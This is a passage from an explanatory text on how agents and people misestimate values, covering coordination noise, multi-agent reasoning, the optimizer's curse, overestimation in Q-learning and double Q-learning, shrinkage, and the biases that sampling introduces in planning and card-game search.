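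Frydman and Nunnari (2021), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested whether people behave as if they had such noise even when they can read the payoffs exactly. Pairs of people played 300 rounds in which each person chose whether to invest. Investing paid 63 if both invested and 47 otherwise, while not investing paid a displayed number θ. By the same calculation as for the hunters, the threshold is (47 + 63)/2 = 55.

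In the experiment, investment fell smoothly as θ rose, as if people were following a threshold with some error. The same pattern would also appear if people simply imagined a partner who tossed a coin and then made mistakes. The stronger evidence is that, at the same value of θ, people chose more randomly when θ varied widely over the experiment than when it stayed within a narrow range. Frydman and Nunnari predicted this because people should read numbers more precisely when they see them often. Standard models in which players calculate values exactly and then choose noisily don't predict it.

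In a second experiment, people still made mistakes when they played against a computer whose rule they knew. Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half of the noise in the first experiment came from difficulty in processing the payoffs, and the rest from uncertainty about the partner.

In theory, a precise enough public announcement brings back both equilibria, because everyone knows that everyone has heard it. But in a 2004 experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, public information changed behaviour little. Frydman and Nunnari, who cite the experiment, suggest that people make private errors even when they process public numbers.

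People may also fail to see how useful public information is. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) asked people in pairs to each choose a number close to both an unknown quantity and their partner's number. Each person had a private signal and a signal that both could see. If the two signals are equally precise, someone estimating the quantity alone should give the private signal a weight of 1/2. In the game, if the two aims also matter equally, the best weight is 1/3, because the partner can't see the private signal.

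People used their information roughly correctly when deciding alone but relied too much on private signals in the game. The bias persisted when the other player was a computer playing the equilibrium strategy, so doubts about the other player's rationality don't explain it. It became much smaller when the experimenters told people the best estimate of the other player's private signal. Relying too much on private signals barely reduced people's earnings in the game, but many also bought signals that were more precise than they needed, which did reduce their earnings.

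### Predicting the other agent

So far, the agents have either learned averages or reasoned their way to an equilibrium, but an agent can also model how its partner makes decisions. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

Deeper reasoning needn't lead to a better result. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player hunts hare because stag is worth only 2 on average against a partner who chooses by coin toss, so players at every higher level hunt hare too. In the climbing game, both level-1 players choose *c*. At level 2 the first agent switches to *b*, at level 3 the second agent does too, and nothing changes after that. These players reason their way through the same sequence of choices that Claus and Boutilier's learners made by trial and error, and they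 never choose *a*.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) includes the partner in the hidden state of the POMDP. Shinde and Doshi used this model, the interactive POMDP, for their simulated hackers. After each step, the agent uses each possible model of its partner to predict what the partner did and works out how their joint action changed the world. It then works out how the partner's beliefs would change after each observation the partner may have received. Finally, it uses its own observation to weight each resulting possibility.

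In a two-player version of the tiger problem, a second player listens at the same doors, and the tiger returns to a random door whenever either player opens one. An ordinary POMDP can represent the second player only as noise, such as a fixed 20% chance per turn that that player opens a door.

Suppose a player hears three growls in a row from the left. If it assumes the fixed 20%, it must allow for the tiger having moved between growls, so it values opening the right-hand door at 6.98. But if the second player also waits for a lead of three, nobody could have opened a door during those three turns, so the tiger hasn't moved and opening is worth 9.40. On the fourth turn, 20% is too low rather than too high, because the second player has probably heard much the same growls and has a 62% chance of being ready to open. The ordinary model still uses 20% because, like a fully cursed buyer, it treats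 the other player's action as unrelated to what that player has heard.

The interactive model predicts both turns correctly if it describes the second player accurately. That description may have to include what the second player believes about the first, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit these nested beliefs to a finite depth because exact solutions cannot be computed when the nesting is unlimited.

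### When actions don't match intentions

A partner may also act differently from how it intended. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. With probability ε, a player's action is the opposite of the one it intended.

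An agent that treats the observed action as the state has no way to represent an accident. Mahadew and Shock's agent treats the intention as hidden. If ε is 5% and the agent was 98% sure that its partner meant to cooperate, then after seeing a defection it still gives cooperation a probability of

$$\frac{0.98\times0.05}{0.98\times0.05+0.02\times0.95} = 72\%$$

Each setting ran 30 times for 5,000 rounds. Inferring intentions helped at every noise level against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. When two agents that inferred intentions played each other, inference helped at 5% noise. But between 10% and 15%, their cooperation fell sharply to about a quarter of rounds, and they scored less than agents that ignored intentions, whose results declined gradually.

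Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to beliefs that reinforce each other. One agent mistakes a run of accidents for hostility and retaliates on purpose. The other agent then has real evidence of hostility, learns that cooperation doesn't last, and becomes quicker to retaliate. Each may be reasoning sensibly about the behaviour it sees, but the mistaken inference has helped to produce that behaviour. This can't happen against tit-for-tat, because the opponent's rule never changes. Inference helped less in a stag hunt, where Mahadew and Shock argue that knowing the partner's intentions matters less to the choice.

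### Rewards that fall to others

An agent can predict its partner perfectly and still misvalue an action if the true objective includes rewards that the agent doesn't count. Suppose ten players stand before the tiger's doors and each receives the full reward or penalty when one of them opens a door. One player does all the listening, and only she loses 1 per growl. She opens a door at a lead of three, as she would if playing alone.

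Waiting for a lead of four would take 1.46 more growls on average and raise each player's expected reward from opening by 0.49. Together, the ten players would gain 4.95, against a loss of 1.46 from the extra listening. Her estimates are correct for her own rewards but biased against listening when judged by the group's total reward. Even with only three players, waiting would slightly increase that total.

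The same omission affects the stag hunt. If a hunter counts both catches, switching from hare to stag adds 5 to the total when the partner hunts stag and subtracts 3 when the partner hunts hare. Stag is the better choice whenever the partner is more than 37.5% likely to hunt stag, which is half the selfish threshold.

One correction is to give every agent the total reward G. This makes their aims agree, but each agent then finds it hard to see its own effect among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewards that satisfy two conditions, which Matignon and colleagues summarize. An agent's reward should rise when the total does, and it should depend more on the agent's own action than on the actions of others. A difference reward meets the first condition and improves on the total in the second:

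$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here *a_i* is agent *i*'s action, *a_−i* is the other agents' actions, and *c_i* is a fixed default action. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so changing the agent's action changes D_i and G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes rewards that the agent had no influence on.

Suppose 50 pairs hunt at once, everyone chooses by coin toss, and the default is hare. One hunter's choice of stag adds an average of 1 to the total, but the other 49 pairs make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 15, which hides this effect. Difference rewards cancel out the other pairs' contribution. A hunter learning from the total would need about 28 times as many tries to measure the advantage of stag as well as one learning from difference rewards.

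Difference rewards don't solve the coordination problem. If the partner is certain to hunt hare, switching to stag still lowers the total by 3, so both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. In the climbing game, against a random partner, the first agent's average for *a* stays 8 below its average for *c*, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both. Working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently also requires a model of the total reward and knowledge of what the others did, which an agent that cannot see everything may lack.

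Other designers add a preference for fairness to each agent's reward. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show that this can backfire when agents have unequal prospects. In their example, two prisoners each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, and a previous conviction adds five years to one prisoner's sentence in every case. If both cooperate, the prisoner without a record serves one year and the prisoner with a record serves six. If only the prisoner with a record defects, they serve three years and five years respectively.

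A common fairness rule subtracts α points from an agent's reward for every point by which others are ahead. Without the rule, the prisoner with the record gains 1 point by defecting on a cooperator. With it, defecting also narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so the gain rises to 1 + 3α. The rule is meant to support cooperation, but here it makes defection more attractive because it penalises a gap caused by circumstances as if behaviour had caused it.

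Demir and colleagues instead compare agents by where each one's reward falls between its own worst and best outcomes. Both prisoners then score 0.67 when they cooperate, and the false gap disappears. They also give more weight to fairness for agents with more influence, and use feedback that each agent can get locally instead of everyone's rewards. In unequal versions of standard test environments, agents with these changes learned to cooperate faster than those with the older fairness rules, and local feedback worked as well as full access to the others' rewards.

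## Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Even with no other players to predict, an agent with a correct model, belief and objective can overvalue its actions if it has too little time to calculate their exact values. It then has to estimate each value by simulating some possible futures and averaging the results. These averages are noisy, and choosing the action with the highest one favors actions whose values were overestimated.

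One example is the tiger player that estimates the value of opening at a lead of two by averaging ten simulations. It opens in 74% of cases, expecting 10, and listens in the rest, expecting 7.84. Its expectation averages 9.43, but the actions it chooses are worth only 6.99 on average. It therefore overestimates by 2.44, even though neither action's estimate is biased.

The proof takes two lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in this form. Let v be the true value of an option and V an unbiased estimate of it. Call the option with the highest estimate *c* and the truly best option *b*. Then

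$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_c - v_b \;\ge\; V_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *c*, and the second because *c* has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the agent's disappointment, on the left-hand side, averages zero or more. It averages zero only if the same truly best option has the highest estimate every time.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse (the winner's curse in auctions has the same structure, with rival bidders supplying the estimates). In their simplest example, three options have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it is disappointed by that much on average. This average rises more and more slowly as options are added, from 0.56 with two options to 1.03 with four,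 1.54 with ten, about 2 with thirty and 3.24 with a thousand.

At the start of the tiger game, opening either door is worth −45. If the player simulates ten openings of each door, the higher of its two estimates averages −35.31, which is 9.69 too high. Forty simulations per door would roughly halve the error.

The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. If the player simulates ten positions for the tiger and uses the same ten for both doors, every position that favours one door counts against the other, and the overestimate rises to 13.5. By contrast, if every estimate is off by the same amount in the same direction, choosing the highest adds no bias.

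Differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, because the agent then picks the best option more often. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures in a correction to their original article, which had reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05. They attribute the mistake to their simulation. The old figures match the amount by which the chosen estimate exceeds the best option's true value on average, which is smaller than the disappointment because the agent sometimes picks a worse option.

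### Maxima inside a plan

An agent that plans ahead takes a maximum at every decision point in the tree, and each maximum adds an upward bias. Averaging over chance events doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same sign in every branch. Suppose each action leads by chance to one of many situations, each with two equally good actions, and the estimate for every action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the situations cancels the noise but leaves a total upward bias of 0.56 with one decision, 1.13 with two successive decisions and 5.64 with ten.

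Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the agent may still be choosing as well as it can at each point, with only the value of the whole tree too high. In 2007, he and two colleagues compared two corrections, a Bayesian model of all the branches together and the parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap generates artificial data from a fitted model to measure how much bias the method produces.

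In the tiger game, the bias raises the estimated value of listening but not of opening, because opening ends the game. Suppose a player at a lead of three correctly values opening at 9.40, and its estimates for both actions after the next growl are unbiased with a standard error of 3. Taking the higher of those two estimates raises its value for listening from 8.58 to 9.81 on average, which is above its value for opening. The player therefore tends to listen when it should open.

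### How Q-learning feeds the bias back

Q-learning takes the same maximum every time it updates an estimate. After an action *a* in state *s* brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is called the target. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that Thrun and Schwartz, who studied its bias in 1993, assumed that the errors in Q are equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. With *m* actions, the target is then too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third of γε for two actions and 82% of γε for ten.

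Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower limit on the overestimate that doesn't require independent errors. If all *m* actions are equally good, and the errors sum to zero but have a mean square of *C*, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The highest estimate is always too high under these conditions, because errors that sum to zero and aren't all zero must include a positive one. Overestimates can also occur without random errors. When the researchers fitted curves to exact values for ten equally good actions, the highest curve was too high almost everywhere, because each curve was wrong in different places between the points it was fitted to.

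More experience reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple task with *k* equally good actions and rewards with standard deviation σ, the overestimate after *n* episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Adding actions increases the overestimate because each action gets fewer trials and the highest estimate is chosen from a larger set of noisy ones.

The inflated target raises Q(s, a), which then enters the targets for earlier states. If an agent keeps returning to the same state and the maximum there always exceeds the average estimate by *b*, the bias *B* in the estimates settles where B = γ(B + b). This gives B = γb/(1 − γ), which is 19 times *b* when γ is 0.95.

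### Double Q-learning

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. The agent keeps two tables, Q^A and Q^B. At each step it acts on both, for example by averaging them, and then picks one table at random to update. If it picks Q^A, it finds the action *a\** with the highest value in Q^A for the next state, but takes that action's value from Q^B:

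$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right]$$

If the algorithm picks Q^B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky run that raises an action's value in Q^A doesn't also raise it in Q^B.

The double estimate can make the target too low. For a single choice, Q^B gives an unbiased value for whichever action Q^A selects. But Q^A may select an inferior action, so the average estimate is below the best action's value unless Q^A is certain to select a best one.

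The table compares both methods for two actions whose values differ by a given gap. An estimate that uses all the data has a standard error of 1, and an estimate that uses half the data has a standard error of √2.

| Gap between the two actions | Error of the single estimate | Error of the double estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.20 |

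The double estimate is less biased only when the gap is below about 0.75. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) similarly concludes that the bias and variance of such methods depend heavily on the problem.

Van Hasselt's main experiment suited the double estimate well because nearly all the actions were equally good. In a game of roulette, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing, which is the best choice. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of updates so far, valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, it valued them at about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

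By the end, the values of the bets differed by only a few cents, so taking the maximum added almost no new bias. The old bias persisted because each estimate was updated mostly from the others, which were equally inflated. With a learning rate of 1/n, a shared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many trials.

In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than ordinary Q-learning, but its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer to the correct value of 0.36.

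### What later methods do

DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, calculates its targets with an older copy of the network that it updates periodically. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues changed DQN so that the current network selects the action and the older copy estimates its value. This method, Double DQN, cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games and raised the median score by 20%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

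But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates, each using the other in its targets, as in the 2010 method. When the two sets shared most of the network, overestimation fell in 42 games and scores rose in 47.

Separating the estimates more fully reduced the overestimation but didn't improve play. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated action values, and their aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the shared network. Also giving each separate network its own data lowered the estimates again and substantially lowered the scores, perhaps because each network then had less data to learn from. The size of the bias therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent plays.

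Many programs that control continuous movements use clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two estimates as the target. If there is only one action and both estimates have a standard error of 1, the target is too low by 0.56 on average. With two equally good actions, taking the lower estimate for each and then the maximum over actions gives an error of only −0.10, because the two biases almost cancel. With four equally good actions, the error is +0.27. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) lets the designer choose how many estimates to take the minimum over. Using three estimates with two actions would give an error of −0.43, so the right number depends on the task.

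*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that clipping turns any disagreement between the two estimates into lasting underestimation, and adds a penalty for large disagreements. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites evidence that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, can make pessimistic estimates unnecessary. But *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that pessimism is often still needed when an agent learns from a fixed set of records that covers only some actions. Such an agent can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad.

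### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose that before any simulation, an option's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², called the prior. An estimate *V* has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the expected value of the option given the estimate is

$$\hat v = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-\mu)$$

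The formula moves the estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Shrinking noisy estimates toward the prior mean can change which option ranks highest. Suppose two options both have a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 2. Option A has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3. Shrinkage keeps 80% of A's distance from 5 but only 31% of B's, because B's estimate is noisier. The adjusted estimates are 7.4 for A and 6.5 for B, so the agent should choose A.

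The curse disappears if every estimate is a correct posterior mean, which is the option's expected value given everything the agent has observed. The agent's choice depends only on those observations, so the expected value of whichever option it picks still equals the estimate. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the agent knows only the estimate, and a high estimate is more likely to contain a positive error.

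### Overstated value and wrong choice

If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the same point by the same fraction and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same spread. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average. Halving the estimates removes this bias but doesn't change which option the agent picks. An agent that could see the true values would get 0.85 on average, but no rule based on these estimates can beat 0.60.

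The inflated value still does harm when the agent compares it with something it has valued correctly. In the roulette experiment, the agent's costly error was to rank every bet above walking away. How it ranked the bets against each other hardly mattered.

Choosing the highest estimate goes wrong more directly when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label adds the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to that number. The resulting labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Choosing the box with the highest label, 60, therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

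The agent can use the labels to avoid this mistake. Their variance is 71.5, and the dice alone would give 66.5, so the true contents probably vary little, with a variance of about 5. The formula therefore keeps only 7% of each label's distance from their average of 48.6. The label of 60 becomes an estimate of 49.4, so the agent takes the box with 50. However, the two values are close, and nine labels give only a rough estimate of a variance.

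### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian correction needs probability distributions that the agent may have no way of knowing. The choice between A and B, for example, depends on the prior standard deviation. B is better if it is above about 3.3, and A is better if it is below.

A badly chosen prior can also replace one bias with another. Suppose the tiger player can't calculate the probability of meeting the tiger and, before simulating, treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten simulated openings without a tiger, it puts the probability at 1/12 and values opening at 0.83. At a lead of two the correct value is 6.68, so the prior has turned an estimate that was 3.32 too high into one that is 5.85 too low. The player is right to listen at this lead, but ten simulations can never give opening a value above 0.83, so it keeps listening at every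 lead.

Organisations that make many similar decisions can learn the prior from their records. Web companies, for example, test thousands of changes on random groups of users and adopt those that seem to work. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after this kind of selection. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to limit the damage from a wrong prior. In a longer version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in tests at Meta, where they developed it.

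An agent facing an unfamiliar decision has no such records. For this case, Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors without the true value falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 6, A's estimate can be too high by 2 standard errors and B's by only 1.33, so the agent chooses A. With any minimum between 7 and 10, it chooses B. The method needs no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum the agent sets.

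## Which possible futures get sampled

Choosing the highest of several estimates inflates values, but an agent can also misjudge a single action because of which futures it samples. Suppose a tiger player estimates the value of opening the quieter door by averaging the rewards from ten simulated openings. At a lead of one, the tiger is behind that door with probability 15%, so there is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that it appears in none of the simulations. The player would then estimate the value of opening at 10, when the true value is −6.5.

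### Rare outcomes that never come up

The rarer the tiger, the more often a small sample misses it.

| Lead | Chance of the tiger | Chance that ten samples miss it | Correct value of opening | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | −6.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 74% | 6.68 | 98 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 95% | 9.40 | 547 |

The estimates are still unbiased, because at a lead of two, the 26% that contain a tiger are too low by 9.26 on average, which exactly balances the errors in the rest. But a player has only one estimate when it has to decide, and that estimate is probably too high. If the rare outcome were a large prize instead of a tiger, most estimates would be too low.

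A player's simulations miss the tiger less often at a lead of one than at a lead of two, but opening instead of listening loses 12.66 at a lead of one and only 1.17 at a lead of two. A player that always listens at even odds, and otherwise compares ten fresh simulated openings with the correct value of listening, earns about 1.2 per game, while the best policy earns 5.16.

### People who learn from samples

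*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people make similar mistakes. In the study, 100 students chose between gambles for real money. Half read the odds. The others pressed buttons on a screen to draw outcomes from each gamble, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Four of the six problems were as follows.

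| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after drawing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The students who drew samples chose as if rare outcomes mattered less. They were more willing to risk a rare loss and less interested in a rare prize. They drew a median of 15 samples per problem, or about seven per option, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the third problem, 18 of the 25 students who drew samples never saw the 32.

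The outcomes the students saw strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Prospect theory's probability weights made the tiger player wait too long, because they inflated a 3.0% chance of the tiger to 8.1%. A player that learned about the door from seven draws would instead open it too soon. At a lead of two, none of the draws would show a tiger 81% of the time.

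Small samples may not be the whole explanation. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error accounts for the difference between the two groups, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events beyond what this error explains. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, and the first half only 59%. If people give recent draws more weight, they will neglect rare events even in large samples, because a rare event has seldom happened recently. But the same pattern could arise if people stopped drawing once they had made up their minds based on the latest results.

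### Solving each sampled world separately

Card-playing programs often use Perfect Information Monte Carlo search, which deals the unseen cards at random, works out the best play as if every card were face up, and repeats this for many deals. It then picks the move with the highest average result.

This method lets the plan differ between deals that the player can't tell apart, an error Frank and Basin named strategy fusion in 1998. Suppose the tiger player can take 8 and leave, or give up the 8 and open a door without hearing any growls. The planner opens the right-hand door in sampled worlds where the tiger is on the left, and the left-hand door where it is on the right. It gets 10 in every world, so it turns down the 8. But the real player has to open the same door in both worlds, which is worth −45 on average.

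More samples don't help, because every sampled world gives the same 10. Like QMDP, this kind of search assigns no value to information, as *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* points out.

Strategy fusion doesn't always change which action the planner chooses. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) explains that it causes a wrong move only if the best action differs between worlds and a better safe option exists elsewhere. If leaving were worth −50 instead of 8, the planner would correctly go to the doors, although it would still overestimate their value by 55.

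Cazenave and Ventos describe a hand with the same structure in *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*. The player and the exposed hand opposite have four spades each, and between them they hold every high spade except the queen. To win all four spade tricks, the player has to guess which opponent has the queen. The search is given the queen's location in every deal, so it always makes the right play and counts the four tricks as certain. Cazenave and Ventos put the true chance of winning all four at 50%.

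The error can also make an action look too bad, if the search gives the opponent knowledge it could not have. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, give the example of a player who can either leave with a payoff of −0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The player chooses first and the opponent then chooses without seeing that choice, so the game is worth 0 if both play well. But in each sampled world the opponent knows the player's choice and beats it. The search therefore values playing at −1 and chooses the −0.6 for leaving.

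To address strategy fusion, Arjonilla and colleagues plan the first few moves under the rule that a player must take the same action in situations it can't tell apart. Their search then solves each world separately. They prove that planning more moves this way never increases the number of situations in which strategy fusion occurs, and that planning far enough removes it from any finite game. However, this number doesn't measure how wrong the values are, and planning further requires more samples.

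Frank and Basin also described an error called non-locality, which arises because an opponent who knows more can steer the game. Cazenave and Ventos give an example with three possible worlds that only the opponent can tell apart. Suppose the worlds are equally likely. After the player's first move, the opponent chooses position A or position B. At A, the player can pick a plan that wins only in world 1 or one that wins in worlds 2 and 3. At B, the best plan wins only in world 1.

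The plan that wins in two worlds is the better one at A if A is considered alone, but a player who picks it will always lose, because the opponent will go to A only in world 1 and to B in the other two. A player who would pick the other plan at A wins in world 1 wherever the opponent goes. The opponent's choice depends on what the opponent knows, so reaching A is bad news for the player, just as a car owner's acceptance of an offer is bad news for the buyer.

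Given enough time, Cazenave and Ventos's search corrects both errors under the assumption that the opponents see everything. It applies one plan to all the worlds, and at each position it keeps every plan that no other plan equals or beats in every world, instead of only the plan with the best average. It outperformed the usual search at bridge.

### Why this search still plays well

Despite these errors, programs that solve sampled deals have matched human experts at bridge and skat, a German card game. But *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that solving sampled deals gave the right answer on 66% of a set of bridge problems, while a method that corrects for strategy fusion solved over 95%.

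Long and colleagues tried to explain the search's good results by testing it in artificial games against an almost optimal opponent. The search did worst when a player could nearly always change the result with the last move. It values moves as if the player will make the right choice later, so in such games earlier moves don't seem to matter. It should do better in games where each card played reveals hidden information, because the assumption that the player will soon know everything is more accurate there.

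In 3,000 games of skat that were still undecided with three tricks left, the search lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with near-optimal play. Only about 15% of games are undecided at that stage, so the average loss over all deals is about 0.06 points. In a tournament of 180 deals this adds up to 11 points, while the standard deviation of a player's score is 778. But these figures cover only the last three tricks, when few cards are still hidden, and earlier mistakes could lose more points.

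Results were less favourable in Gin Rummy. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) tested a search that deals the unseen cards at random before each simulated game. It won at most 26% of games against their rule-based expert. A version that could see the opponent's cards won 85% of games when it ran 120 simulations per move.

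The ordinary search does worse than the expert because of how it uses its information, not because cards are hidden. The expert looks only at its own hand and the top discard, and would win about half its games against a copy of itself. The search has at least as much information. One weakness is that it deals every unseen card with equal probability, although an opponent's discards are evidence about which cards they kept.

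Programs still use the method in large games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) applies it to an online card game and describes a new game engine that simulates 443 times as many games per second as a standard one. Faster simulation makes the search less likely to miss a rare event, but it doesn't reduce strategy fusion.

### Options dropped after a bad start

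So far, the results of the samples haven't affected how many more the agent takes. But agents often stop trying an action that starts badly, and this biases their estimates downward. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an action brings 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an agent tries it a second time only if the first try brings 1. Half the time, the estimate stays at −1. Otherwise, the agent averages 1 with a new result, which gives 0.5 on average. The estimate therefore averages −0.25, although the action is worth 0.

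More data can make this bias worse. If the agent keeps trying the action after a good start until it knows the value exactly, its good first estimates fall to 0 while its bad ones stay at −1, so the average becomes −0.5. Similarly, including more terms of the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … can move the result further from the total, 0.69. The first term alone is 1, and adding only the next three positive terms gives 1.68.

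In 2018, Nie and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, collecting more data on the options that look best makes the average for each option too low in expectation. The optimizer's curse can still make the estimate for the option the agent picks too high. With two of the actions above, on average each estimate is 0.25 too low, but the higher of the two is 0.19 too high.

The tiger player can fall into this trap over many games. Suppose it knows that listening at a lead of three is worth 8.58, but has to learn the value of opening from its own results. It opens for as long as its average stays above 8.58. If it meets a tiger in any of its first 77 openings, which has a 34% chance, the average falls below 8.58 and it stops opening at that lead. It then waits for a lead of four and earns 4.19 per game instead of 5.16. It never discovers the mistake, because it gets no more results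 from opening at three. If early luck instead makes opening look too good, the player keeps opening and its average gradually falls to the correct 9.40.

Stopping early may bias an estimate without changing the choice. Suppose a planner simulates up to ten openings at a lead of two and stops as soon as one reveals a tiger. Its estimates average 0.93, while a planner that always completes ten simulations averages 6.68, the correct value. Both planners choose to open in the same 74% of cases, when none of the ten simulations reveals a tiger.

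### Sampling extreme outcomes on purpose

An agent that worries about missing the tiger can simulate it more often than it really occurs, and then give those simulations less weight. This is importance sampling again, applied to simulations instead of old records. If *p(x)* is an outcome's true probability, *q(x)* is the probability with which the agent samples it, and *r(x)* is its reward, the estimate from *N* samples is

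$$\hat Q = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r(x_i), \qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This estimate is unbiased if every possible outcome has some chance of being sampled. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. Lev-Yehudi, Novitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs*, note that this variant is biased but, under weak assumptions, approaches the correct value as the sample grows.

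Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu proposed in 2018 that people sample in a similar way when they imagine what might happen. In their model, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its value is from the average. For a gamble with two outcomes, this means imagining each one half the time. (The rule requires a rough idea of the average, which is what the agent is trying to find.)

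The table shows what happens when a tiger player takes ten samples and compares the result with the correct value of listening. The player should listen at a lead of two and open a door at a lead of three.

| Method | Average estimate at a lead of two | How often it opens at a lead of two | How often it opens at a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.68 | 74% | 95% |
| Tiger half the time, weighted sum divided by ten | 6.68 | 38% | 62% |
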